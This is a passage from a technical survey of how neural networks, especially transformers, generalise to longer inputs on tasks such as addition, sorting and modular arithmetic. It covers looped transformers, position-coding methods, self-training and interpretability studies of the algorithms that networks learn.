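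According to the summary in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, plain recurrent networks and transformers failed to generalise on non-regular tasks. LSTMs solved regular and counting tasks, which fits their ability to add 1 to a number in their state. Only networks with a stack or a tape generalised on context-free and context-sensitive tasks, and only on some of them. Networks sometimes failed to generalise even when they fitted their training data perfectly. These tasks thus seem to require the right kind of memory, but a network that has it may still not learn to use it.

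### A learned program with a proof

None of these experiments could establish that a network was correct at every size. *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) gave the first proof of perfect generalisation for a learned neural program. It did this by restricting what each step of the procedure can depend on.

In the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, designed by Scott Reed and Nando de Freitas, an LSTM operates a scratch pad by calling small subprograms. For addition, the pad has one row for each of the two numbers, one for the carries and one for the answer, with a pointer in each row. At each step, the LSTM receives the four symbols under the pointers and the name of the current subprogram. It then chooses a subprogram to call next, or returns to the one that called the current subprogram. Ordinary code writes the symbols and moves the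 pointers.

In the original version, the main program, ADD, is a loop that calls one subprogram to add the current column and another to move the pointers left. The LSTM's internal state carries over from column to column, so after a thousand columns it may be in a state that never occurred in training. Cai and colleagues changed the training examples so that ADD handles one column and then calls itself. The LSTM's state resets to zero at every call, so the network starts the thousandth column in the same state as the first.

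They did the same for two sorting methods, bubble sort and quicksort, and for topological sort, which orders points connected by arrows so that every arrow leads forwards. The networks trained on the same problems with and without recursion, and the table shows their accuracy on 30 random problems of each size.

| Task | Largest training problem | Test problem | Without recursion | With recursion |
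|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 2 items | 3 items | 6.7% | 100% |
| Bubble sort | 2 items | 90 items | 0% | 100% |
| Quicksort | 5 items | 11 items | 73.3% | 100% |
| Quicksort | 5 items | 70 items | 0% | 100% |
| Topological sort | 5 points | 5 points | 6.7% | 100% |
| Topological sort | 5 points | 70 points | 0% | 100% |

The training sets were tiny, with 100 examples for bubble sort, four for quicksort and one for this test of topological sort. For a variant of bubble sort, the networks trained on arrays of six and seven items. Without recursion, accuracy was 87 percent on seven items, 7 percent on eight and zero on nine. A constant error rate per step wouldn't make accuracy fall so suddenly. The network seems instead to have come to rely on the length of its training examples, as Cai and colleagues suspected.

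Both versions passed every addition test, up to 5,000 digits, after training on 200 examples of at most three digits, but Cai and colleagues could prove only the recursive one correct. In a harder test, with just five one-digit sums for training, the recursive version could add long numbers made up of the same pairs of digits, and the other version couldn't.

The proof compares the network with a correct reference program. Cai and colleagues first use the reference program to list every sequence of observations that the network can encounter within a single call. The list is finite because recursion limits the number of steps in each call. They then find ordinary problems that together produce every sequence on the list. Finally, they run the trained network on these problems and check that each step matches the reference program.

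If every step matches, the network is correct on inputs of any length. The first call adds its column correctly and passes the rest of the sum to a new call, which does the same, until no columns remain. Without recursion, a single call can run for any number of steps, so there are infinitely many sequences to check.

For addition, each call involves at most two neighbouring columns. These contain four digits and an incoming carry of 0 or 1, which already allows 20,000 combinations. The team's verification set has 20,181 problems, assuming that the two numbers have the same number of digits and no leading zeros. The network solved all of them after training on only 200 examples. Verifying topological sort required 73 graphs, and verifying quicksort required a single array of ten items. One array is enough because the quicksort network receives only the answers to four yes-or-no questions,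 such as whether one item is at most as large as another, not the items themselves. For bubble sort, the team had to switch to a similar input to make the proof manageable.

Repetition reduces an infinite task to a small finite one, as with the eight-row table for binary addition. The proof covers every case of the finite task without requiring an interpretation of the network's weights. It assumes that the scratch pad can grow and that the code moving the pointers is correct.

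The method requires supervision of every step. Each training example is a full record of which subprogram called which, with what arguments, and someone needs a working program to produce it. The recursion is also in those records, so the network didn't discover it. The network did infer from a few examples the right choice in situations they hadn't covered. This is generalisation, but it is much less than inferring an algorithm from questions and answers. The method also becomes impractical when the inputs are images of digits or recorded speech, because there are too many possible observations to check. Cai and colleagues hoped to reduce the supervision in later work.

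### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly to the whole input, and researchers usually train it only on final answers. The experiments in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* used tasks that a loop of simple operations can solve in about one repetition per input symbol. Binary addition is one such task. Each round adds every column without carrying and records the carries as a second number, and the next round adds these two numbers in the same way. For 6 + 3, or 110 + 011, the first round gives 101 with carries 100. The second gives 001 with carries 1000, and the third gives 1001 with no carries, which is 9. Adding two n-bit numbers takes at most n + 1 rounds, and a transformer can process all the columns in a round at once.

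The networks trained on inputs shorter than 20 symbols. Each training example came with the number of loops to run, which equaled the input's length. The same layers therefore had to give a correct answer after, say, seven loops on one input and eight on another, which encourages the network to learn a step that it can repeat. The network also received the original input again at every loop, much as in Bansal and colleagues' remedy for overthinking.

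On parity, the looped networks were nearly perfect on inputs of more than 40 bits. On addition and copying, they were nearly perfect on inputs ten symbols longer than any in training, where ordinary transformers failed. These results are averages over five training runs, with 6,400 random test inputs at each length. An output counted as correct only if all of it was correct.

In these tests, the network again received the correct number of loops. This gave it a substantial hint about when to stop and built in the assumption that the work grows in proportion to the input. The team also tried running the network for longer and picking the loop with the highest confidence. This worked almost as well on addition and copying, where the answer stayed stable for a while once the network had reached it. On parity, the answer kept changing, so choosing the right loop for a single input was less reliable.

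Kohli and colleagues didn't match the number of loops to the problem, because outside the laboratory people usually don't know in advance how many steps a problem needs. Their models had to memorise 2,000 facts and then combine them in chains without writing out intermediate steps. In one comparison, all models trained on chains of up to 12 hops. When given more loops in the test, a model trained with six loops reached 14 hops, while one trained with eight loops and one trained with a random number from two to eight both reached 19. Without the extra loops, the models struggled with chains longer than those in training. Ordinary transformers with up to 24 layers didn't extrapolate to longer chains.

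The models' progress in training suggests that finding the rule was the hard part. The model with a random number of loops needed over 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops. After that, each extra hop, up to 22, took roughly 8,000 steps or fewer. But a model that had fully learned the rule would need no further training for longer chains.

Overthinking limits these models too. As the number of loops rises, the model's margin for the correct answer over its closest competitor grows to a peak and then shrinks. The peak is lower for longer chains, so they have less margin to lose. Kohli and colleagues found that giving the model its input again at every loop didn't solve the problem in these models. They therefore fail the standard proposed in the previous section, because extra loops eventually do harm.

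The results also depend on the initial weights. Kohli and colleagues set some of them to zero, so that at first each loop leaves its input unchanged. When they used ordinary random weights and trained one design five times, some runs improved with more loops during testing, but another didn't.

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained both kinds of looped transformer and found that errors tended to persist and accumulate on very long inputs. They also found that correct answers on inputs longer than those used in training don't guarantee that a model has followed the intended steps.

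### Exact results with much of the algorithm built in

Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, report much better generalisation from even smaller examples. They trained a looped transformer to evaluate bracketed expressions with only one or two levels of nesting. It then correctly answered all 100 test problems at each level from 3 to 30 in each of three tasks: Boolean logic, arithmetic modulo 10, and operations on short lists of digits, such as finding the largest. The longest problem had 41,389 tokens. All ten training runs succeeded on arithmetic, as did nine out of ten on each of the other tasks.

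Each pass evaluates all the most deeply nested expressions at once and replaces them with their values. For example, ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)) becomes 1 AND 1 after one pass and 1 after the second. An expression with d levels therefore takes d passes.

The design supplies most of this procedure before training begins:

| Part of the procedure | Built into the design | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the deepest expressions | Adding up a value for each symbol from both ends and marking where the total is highest | Whether each symbol counts as +1, 0 or −1 |
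| Keeping expressions apart | A mask that confines attention to one expression at a time | Nothing |
| Gathering the symbols | Adding together the symbols that attention selects | Which types of symbol to select |
| Working out the value | A small network whose outputs snap to exact symbols | The table of values |
| Updating the text | Leaving everything outside the mask unchanged | Nothing |
| Stopping | Ending when no brackets remain | Nothing beyond the values in the first row |

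To find the most deeply nested expressions, the network only has to learn to count an opening bracket as +1, a closing bracket as −1 and every other symbol as 0. Boolean expressions use seven symbols, so there are 3⁷, or 2,187, ways to assign these three values. The Boolean model has 280 parameters: seven set the symbol values, 56 control attention, and the remaining 217 belong to the small network that evaluates expressions. That network has only eight cases to learn, three each for AND and OR, where the order of the inputs doesn't matter, and two for NOT.

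Training also helps the network by matching the number of passes to the depth of each expression. The training targets help too, because they specify where in the text the final answer must appear and leave every other position blank.

All this makes exact generalisation much less surprising. The network converts its outputs to exact symbols after every pass, so small errors can't build up as they do in other looped transformers. Ito and colleagues prove that the design is correct at any depth for weights that they set by hand. The trained networks often ended up with different attention weights, so the proof doesn't automatically cover them. But someone could probably verify a trained network much as Cai and colleagues did, because the result for one innermost expression depends only on the symbols inside it, and there are finitely many such expressions to check.

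Ito and colleagues also trained standard looped transformers on the same bracketed expressions and told them how many passes to run. On Boolean logic, 13 of 15 runs learned the training examples, but their accuracy at three levels fell to between 50 and 61 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On the other two tasks, only 3 of 15 runs learned the training examples in the allotted time, so those comparisons are weaker. The Boolean results suggest that the built-in counting, masking and exact symbols account for much of the success, and that the brackets alone don't make the task easy.

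The design also relies on complete brackets, which show the network the order of the steps. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that it can't directly handle long addition, where each carry depends on the columns before it and no brackets mark the order.

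## Experiments with standard transformers trained on short inputs

A standard transformer can't repeat a step within one pass. Addition has become a popular test of whether such a model, trained on short inputs, can handle longer ones. In the experiments below, a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right.

### The failure to add longer numbers

In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) trained T5, a family of pretrained language models, on questions such as "What is 52 plus 148?" They got the best results by writing a place marker after each digit, so that 832 became 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0. With these markers, the models learned to add 60-digit numbers when the training data included numbers that long. But models trained on numbers of up to 15 digits couldn't add 20-digit numbers, whether they had 220 million, 770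 million or 3 billion parameters.

Training on longer examples helped more than training on more examples. After training on numbers of up to 30 digits, the 770-million-parameter model got 20 to 50 percent of 60-digit sums right, whether it had seen 100,000 examples or 10 million. Yang and colleagues count this as generalisation, which is a lenient standard. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 98.8 percent on 60-digit sums, but only after training on numbers of up to 50 digits.

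In one 60-digit sum, the 770-million-parameter model wrote the right markers from 10e60 down to 10e38, jumped to 10e27, and then continued correctly to the end. Models of other sizes skipped markers in the same way. We would not expect a model that repeated one step for each digit to skip ten of them.

### Positions and columns

Attention alone ignores word order, so most transformers add a position code to each token. An absolute code has a separate vector for each position in the text. If the model learns these vectors, training adjusts only the ones it uses. With one token per digit or sign, adding two 15-digit numbers takes up to 48 positions, including the answer, and adding two 20-digit numbers takes up to 63. If the model was trained only on sums of up to 15 digits, the last 15 vectors would still have their random starting values.

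A digit's position in the text also doesn't determine which column of the sum it belongs to. Matching digits are 16 places apart in a 15-digit sum and 21 places apart in a 20-digit one, so a model that has learned to look 16 places back will add the wrong digits in the longer sum. Relative position codes, which give the distance between two tokens, have the same problem. T5 uses them, so untrained vectors for absolute positions can't explain its failure.

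Training can cover all the absolute position vectors if each example starts at a random position. According to *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), this improved results on longer inputs in simple formal-language tasks but didn't make them perfect, and removing the vectors altogether had a similar effect. In *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024), neither approach generalised well on addition.

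Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, split each step of addition into finding the right two digits and adding them to the carry. They expected finding the digits to be the hard part, because the adding involves only 200 cases (100 pairs of digits, each with or without a carry). The errors supported this. Models trained on 10-digit sums often added a neighbouring digit by mistake in 11-digit sums, and errors were about as common in sums without carries as with them.

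### Reversed digits and index hints

When a model writes the answer to an addition problem from left to right, it has to write the first digit before it has worked out any carries. The answer to 4999 + 5000 starts with a 9 and the answer to 4999 + 5001 starts with a 1, although the problems differ only in their last digit. If the model writes the units first, each new digit depends on just two input digits and a carry.

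Zhou and colleagues found that reversing the digits improved generalisation with every position code they tried. But in earlier experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, a 220-million-parameter model trained on numbers of up to 50 digits got 86 percent of 60-digit sums right with the digits in the usual order and none with the digits reversed. Whether reversal helps therefore depends on the rest of the setup.

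Index hints are labels that mark matching digits. With hints, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1, and the model can match letters instead of counting places. The signposts of Kraus and colleagues generalise this idea. Zhou and colleagues used 102 labels and started each training example at a random one, so that short sums together covered all the labels. Without hints, none of the four position codes they compared generalised to longer sums.

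Their best recipe combined reversed digits, index hints, randomised positions and FIRE, a relative position encoding that learns how distance should affect attention. A 25-million-parameter model trained on sums of up to 40 digits got over 98 percent of 100-digit sums right. With the same recipe, training on up to 10 digits gave no generalisation, training on up to 20 generalised only to 25 digits, and training on up to 30 generalised to 45, so a team that stopped at 30 might have dismissed the method.

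### The same data, different algorithms

The 98 percent figure comes from the best of ten runs, which used the same examples in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. Every run was perfect on new sums of up to 40 digits, but accuracy on longer sums varied widely between runs. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes results ranging from near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits to zero accuracy at 90.

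Zhou and colleagues then combined three sets of initial weights with five orderings of the data. Changing only the order often changed the results a lot, although some initial weights did well with any order. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during a single training run. Using larger models didn't noticeably reduce the variation. A model with 5 million parameters reached 80 percent accuracy on 100-digit sums, better than one with 268 million.

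Training on short sums didn't determine how the model would handle long ones, so its performance on them depended on chance. The best run shows that training can produce a model that works well at 100 digits, but identifying that run requires testing on long sums.

Some of the weaker runs had learned the procedure. Excluding two runs with almost no correct answers, over 90 percent of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit, which looks more like an occasional error in applying the procedure than a missing rule. But the error rate per step can't have been the same at every input length. If it had been, and errors were independent, a run that got 80 percent of 100-digit sums right would have got about 8 percent of 40-digit sums wrong, and these runs got none wrong. Each step was less reliable on longer inputs, and attention dilution is one possible reason.

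### Position codes tied to digit place

McLeish and colleagues used position codes, called "Abacus" codes, that give each digit's place within its number, counting from the units, so digits in the same column have the same code. In training, the count starts at a random value from 1 to 100, which gives the model practice with high codes on short sums.

After training on up to 20 digits, a standard transformer with these codes averaged 92.9 percent accuracy on longer sums of up to 100 digits. A version that also repeated its layers and received the input again at each layer reached 99.1 percent. Both figures are averages of three runs. The codes stop working at about 120 digits because training never uses the codes beyond that point. A wider range of starting values would raise this limit but not remove it.

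Cho and colleagues developed a similar method, position coupling, which gives digits in the same column of the question and the answer the same position number. A single-layer transformer trained on sums of up to 30 digits got a median of more than 95 percent of 200-digit sums right across eight runs. Training on up to 10 digits was enough for 70-digit sums, and training on up to 20 was enough for 135-digit sums. However, the team chose the best version from each run by its loss on 200-digit sums, so long examples influenced the result. Index hints did much worse in these experiments, failing completely from 70 digits on.

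A single layer is enough because the answer written so far reveals the carry. In 653 + 49 = 702, the tens digits add up to 9 but the tens digit of the answer is 0. A carry must therefore have come in from the units, and another must go out to the hundreds. The model can work this out from three digits in one column. Cho and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer whose vectors contain d numbers can add numbers of up to

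2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2

digits, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With d = 57, that is already more than a million digits. The proof sets the weights by hand, though the attention patterns in a trained model looked strikingly similar.

### Copying a tape

*Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) used a chain of thought that imitates a Turing machine's tape. Each line copies the previous one with a few small changes. For 4324 + 139, the model writes the lines below. The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the digits it is adding.

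| Line | Step |
|---|---|
| 4324+139 | The question |
| 432e+13j(1,3) | 4 + 9 = 13: carry 1, answer so far 3 |
| 43c+1d(0,63) | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6: carry 0, answer so far 63 |
| 4d+b(0,463) | 3 + 1 = 4: carry 0, answer so far 463 |
| e+^(0,4463) | 4 and no digit below it: answer 4463 |
| 4463 | The answer |

The model needs to copy well, so it uses a position code that had worked for copying. Some attention heads attend only to the last few tokens, while others attend to all tokens without any position information. After training on up to 50 digits in each task, the model got 98 percent of 100-digit sums right and 97 percent of multiplications of 100-digit numbers by one-digit or three-digit numbers. Results on longer inputs still varied between runs.

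A 100-digit sum takes about 100 lines, so 98 percent accuracy means roughly one mistake in 5,000 lines. Each sum also takes around 15,000 characters, because the model keeps copying the digits it hasn't used yet.

To test whether the format suits other algorithms, Hou and colleagues generated ten random Turing machines, each with 5 states and 15 symbols, and trained a model on each. The models were almost perfect on tapes two to three times as long as those in training. But they only had to carry out one step, and the researchers acknowledge that errors could accumulate over many steps. Their proof that transformers can run such programs also assumes that no short sequence of symbols appears twice in the input, which is usually true of random strings but not of a number with a long row of zeros.

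| Method | Longest sums in training | Longer sums tested | Accuracy | How reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints and FIRE (Zhou and colleagues) | 40 digits | 100 digits | over 98% | Best of 10 runs |
| Abacus codes, repeated layers (McLeish and colleagues) | 20 digits | Up to 100 digits | 99.1% | Mean of 3 runs |
| Position coupling (Cho and colleagues) | 30 digits | 200 digits | over 95% | Median of 8 runs |
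| Tape-like chain of thought (Hou and colleagues) | 50 digits | 100 digits | 98% | Varied with the seed |

### Training on its own answers

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) changed the training procedure instead of the position code. A model that can add 16-digit numbers can often add 17-digit numbers too, so the team had it answer 50,000 addition problems with 17-digit numbers. They then trained it on its own answers, without supplying the correct ones, and repeated the process with numbers one digit longer each round.

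The model had 14 million parameters and no positional encodings, and it wrote its digits in reverse order. After more than 80 rounds, it was nearly perfect on 100-digit sums. With the same method, a model that started with strings of up to 10 digits learned to copy strings of over 120.

The danger is that the model trains on its own mistakes. If each round inherited all earlier errors and made 1 percent of the remaining answers wrong, only about 60 percent would be right after 50 rounds. Lee and colleagues observed a more abrupt failure, which they call an error avalanche. When they deliberately added false answers, the model tolerated them up to a certain level, beyond which its accuracy on the next length collapsed. It tolerated more after 20 rounds than after 5. Realistic mistakes, such as missing digits or digits that were off by one, did more harm than random numbers, perhaps because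 they form a pattern that the model can learn. The model also tended to memorise its false answers, so more training didn't correct them.

Two filters kept errors low without using correct answers. Wrong answers were often too short, so one filter removed any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. With this filter, a model that had learned to add up to 10 digits in the usual order stayed above 98 percent accuracy up to 70 digits. Without it, the process collapsed after a few rounds.

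The other filter compared answers from five trained models and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. The models averaged 31 percent accuracy when multiplying five-digit by six-digit numbers, but 93.3 percent of the answers that passed the vote were right. With both filters and written-out intermediate steps, the models progressed from 5-digit to 9-digit multiplication with almost perfect accuracy. Without filters, they reached only 13.7 percent on six digits after seven rounds. Voting works only while the models make different mistakes, because an error that four of them share will pass the vote.

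Self-training doesn't meet the standard proposed earlier, that a model should handle larger inputs without any change to its weights. The weights change in every round, and each model has to manage only slightly longer sums than the last. However, the number of extra digits the model could handle without further training grew from round to round, which may mean it was coming closer to a general rule.

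### Multiplication and the layout of digits

Multiplication has been harder to extend to longer numbers than addition because each digit of the answer can depend on many pairs of digits. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that this difficulty comes from writing the numbers in a line and using a model with a fixed number of steps. Wei instead places the product of every pair of binary digits in a grid. At each step, values move diagonally towards the first column, which adds them up and passes carries to the next row.

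For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, the grid starts with four 1s. After one step, the first column holds 1, 2, 1, 0, with the units first. The 2 becomes 0 and carries 1, giving 1, 0, 2, 0, and the next step gives 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 9. Each cell's update depends only on the cell itself and its immediate neighbours.

A network with 321 parameters learned this local rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. Applied repeatedly, it multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits (about 1,200 decimal digits) without error. Wei tested only 50 pairs at each of the longer lengths, so an error rate of almost 6 percent could have gone undetected, but all ten training runs succeeded.

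This network is a cellular automaton, in which every cell follows the same local rule, rather than a transformer. Small transformers given the same grid failed on longer numbers, so the layout alone doesn't make multiplication easy. Wei attributes their failure to an inability to repeat the step reliably, since they and the other networks in the comparison predicted single steps perfectly. That can't be quite right for all of the networks, because one processed each cell in isolation and couldn't have detected a value arriving from a neighboring cell. Most training grids had also already reached their final state, where the correct step is to change nothing, so single-step accuracy may be a weak test of whether a network had learned the rule.

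Much of the multiplication algorithm is built into the setup. The grid contains all the pairwise products before the network starts, each cell's input indicates whether its value is odd or even, and the network trains on correct single steps of the procedure. The network still has to learn how to move and carry the values, but it doesn't discover long multiplication from questions and answers.

The largest results come from *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026). Several of its models added 5,000-digit numbers after training on at most 3 digits, and multiplied 1,000-digit numbers after training on at most 5, the longest tested in each case. The successful models also handled numbers made up entirely of 9s (or of 1s in binary), which random tests would almost never include. But success depended on the training schedule, and these models too learned from records of a correct procedure. The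 researchers also built faulty programs that reproduced such records, so a model could match every recorded step without having learned the right algorithm.

*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) still describes standard transformers as struggling to extend binary addition to longer numbers without index hints.

### How much the designer supplies

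Hou and colleagues criticise earlier methods as tricks for addition that may not work on other tasks. This criticism is serious because finding the right digits was the hard part, and the most successful position codes do it for the model. The model then mainly has to learn the 200-case table and a way to read off the carry. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their method builds a known structure into the transformer, and they leave finding unknown structures to future work.

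Every learner needs some prior, and children also learn to line up the columns before they add, but priors differ in how much of the answer they contain. A preference for short programs is the same for every task, whereas giving digits in the same column the same code requires already knowing how addition works.

Some of the methods also work on other tasks. One model with Abacus codes learned addition and subtraction together and extended both to longer numbers. The codes were less reliable for sorting. After training on lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each, a model with Abacus codes correctly sorted 69 percent of lists of 30-digit numbers, compared with 55 percent for FIRE. On lists of up to 30 numbers, it sorted only 10 percent correctly, compared with 21 percent for FIRE. The codes, which mark each digit's position within its number, helped with longer numbers but not with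 longer lists.

Position coupling also helped with multiplication by two-digit numbers and with filling in the numbers on a Minesweeper board. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) extends the method to sums of more than two numbers and to multiplication in which both numbers vary in length. For each new task, though, people had to design new position numbers to describe the task's structure to the transformer.

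Tape-like chains of thought are more general, since any algorithm can be written that way, but someone has to know the algorithm to produce the training examples. Self-training requires less knowledge of the task. The same procedure worked for addition, copying and finding paths through mazes, although someone still had to rank the problems by difficulty and, for multiplication, supply the intermediate steps.

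In a fairer test of program induction, researchers would fix the format and position codes before choosing the tasks. Hou and colleagues' experiments with random Turing machines come closest, because nobody designed the format around those particular machines. But the training examples gave the result of each step, so the models had to learn a table of 75 rules and copy the rest of the tape, but did not have to work out an algorithm from its final answers.

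## Evidence from inside trained networks

Test scores often can't show which procedure a network uses. Researchers can sometimes find out by studying its weights and its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input.

A pattern in a network's activations doesn't show how the network gets its answers, because it may compute something that it never uses. Researchers test this by intervening on the network. In an ablation, they remove part of the network, for example by setting its output to zero, and measure how the answers change. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. Suppose a network adding 14 and 23 seems to store the carry from the units column in a certain vector. If researchers replace that vector with the one from a sum that has a carry, the answer should change from 37 to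 47. If it stays at 37, the network stores the carry somewhere else or doesn't use one.

### Modular addition

The best-understood case is addition modulo a prime number, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 20 = 7. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on tasks like this first fitted their training examples perfectly but failed on all others. Much later in training, they quite suddenly began to get the others right. This delayed generalisation became known as grokking.

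Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. Their main example was a one-layer transformer trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers modulo 113. This split gives about 3,830 pairs for training and 8,939 for testing (*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, 2026). The network soon fitted the training pairs, but it needed around 10,000 passes through them to get nearly all the test pairs right.

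The trained network adds by rotating points around a circle. It uses a few frequencies w = 2πk/113, each with its own whole number k, and does the following for each one:

1. It represents a as the point (cos wa, sin wa) and b as the point (cos wb, sin wb).
2. It combines them into the point for a + b, using cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb and sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.
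3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c).

The network then adds up the scores from all the frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total. When c is the correct answer, every cosine equals 1. A full turn of the circle corresponds to 113, so wrapping around needs no separate step.

The network in the main example used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would be enough in principle, but a wrong answer would then score 0.998 against 1 for the correct one. With five, the waves all peak at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores about 2.6.

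Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing parts of the network's computation. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on the test pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the formula performed slightly better than the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 percent. The output weights use the neurons' activations along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Deleting those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

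Knowing the procedure also let the team track how it developed during training. They measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use these frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied on them more and more, although its test results hardly changed. The memorised answers faded and test accuracy jumped only after this gradual change.

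The cause seems to be weight decay, a common training rule that keeps shrinking all the weights. The trigonometric procedure fits the data with smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it even when both fit perfectly. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never generalised.

This is strong evidence that gradient descent can replace something like a lookup table with a procedure when given only questions and answers, but it is not evidence about inputs of unlimited size. The unseen pairs the network generalised to were all drawn from the same 113 numbers. Each number is a single token with its own learned vector, and the network has no vector for a 114th. A complete table of the answers would take up about 11 kilobytes, less than the network's roughly 200,000 weights.

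### The Clock and the Pizza

The procedure above became known as the Clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small design change led networks to learn a different procedure. Step 2 of the Clock multiplies numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b, which attention can do because its weights depend on the input. They trained networks on addition modulo 59 in which every position always received the same attention weight, making such multiplication much harder.

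These networks still placed the numbers on circles, but they took the midpoint between the two points. The direction of the midpoint from the centre is half the sum of the two angles, or exactly opposite to that, so it still determines the answer. The region of midpoints that belong to one answer looks like a pair of opposite pizza slices. The score for c becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

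The extra factor makes the method fail on a circle where a and b are opposite each other, because their midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. On an ordinary clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums differ. There are no exact opposites when the modulus is odd, but near-opposites still get very low scores. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left it with one circle, it got 32.8 percent of sums right, and with three it got 91.4 percent. The Pizza formula accounted for over 99 percent of the variation in this network's scores, compared with about 75 percent for the Clock formula.

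Two networks with perfect test scores on the same task thus seemed to use different procedures, but later work has questioned this. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposed a single abstract algorithm behind all such networks. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found that in the Clock network too, the values entering the neurons formed a filled disc, as the midpoints do, rather than the circle the Clock would produce. They concluded that both networks run the same algorithm and that the Clock doesn't arise naturally in practice.

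The two teams mostly measured different things. Zhong and colleagues relied on the networks' final scores, which depended strongly on a − b in one network and much less in the other, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared an earlier stage of the computation. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how similar two computations must be to count as the same algorithm, and there is no agreed standard for this. Both teams agree that the networks compute with circles, which rules out a stored table.

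### Turning transformers into short programs

Researchers can learn about longer inputs only by examining the internals of networks that can read them. The theory of C-RASP predicts that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a suitable program exists, but it doesn't show that a successful transformer runs one. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) developed a method for extracting the program from a transformer's weights.

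The method first rewrites the whole transformer in a version of RASP whose variables refer to tokens and positions, which people can interpret. This translation is exact if the network's normalisation steps, which rescale its vectors, can be replaced with fixed linear ones. The resulting program is enormous because it has a separate variable for every route that information can take through the layers. The method then removes lines that have little effect on the output and replaces learned matrices with standard operations, such as "attend to the token before this one". The team counted an extraction as successful if the shortened program gave the same predictions as the network on at least 90 percent of inputs.

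They trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150.

| Tasks | Transformer generalised to longer inputs? | Number of tasks | Program extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (sorting, copying and so on) | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

Two of the transformers had learned to find the most frequent character in a string. The single-layer one translated into a program of 56 lines, and the four-layer one into a program of 16,201,616 lines. Both programs shrank to equivalent three-line programs, which average over all the characters to get each one's share of the string and use the shares as scores.

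Several extracted programs match what theorists had predicted. To copy a string in which no symbol repeats, the network labels each position with the symbol before it, then finds the position whose label is the symbol it has just written. After writing t in a copy of "k t m", it finds the position labelled t and writes m. This method can't work when symbols repeat, since several positions may have the same label. For brackets nested up to four deep, the network computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. It permits another opening bracket only if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the share of the marker. The C-RASP construction for brackets uses the start marker in the same way, to compare a count with a constant.

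These are the most direct signs so far that transformers which generalise to longer inputs often run short latent programs. However, a program that matches 90 percent of a network's predictions may miss a rare case that the network handles differently. The comparison also stops at 150 symbols, so it doesn't show what the networks would do at a thousand. Failure to extract a program is harder to interpret, because the method failed on five languages that the transformers had generalised on. The team expects such failures when, for example, a network depends on normalisation in a way that no linear step can replace. The six failures on networks that didn't generalise are consistent with those networks having no short program, but don't prove it.

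### Two ways to sort

The extracted programs suggest that short programs tend to work on long inputs. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) found a case where the simpler of two solutions fails on longer lists. They trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer and no position codes, to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. The networks had the same training data but different initial weights, and all of them learned to sort 16 numbers perfectly.

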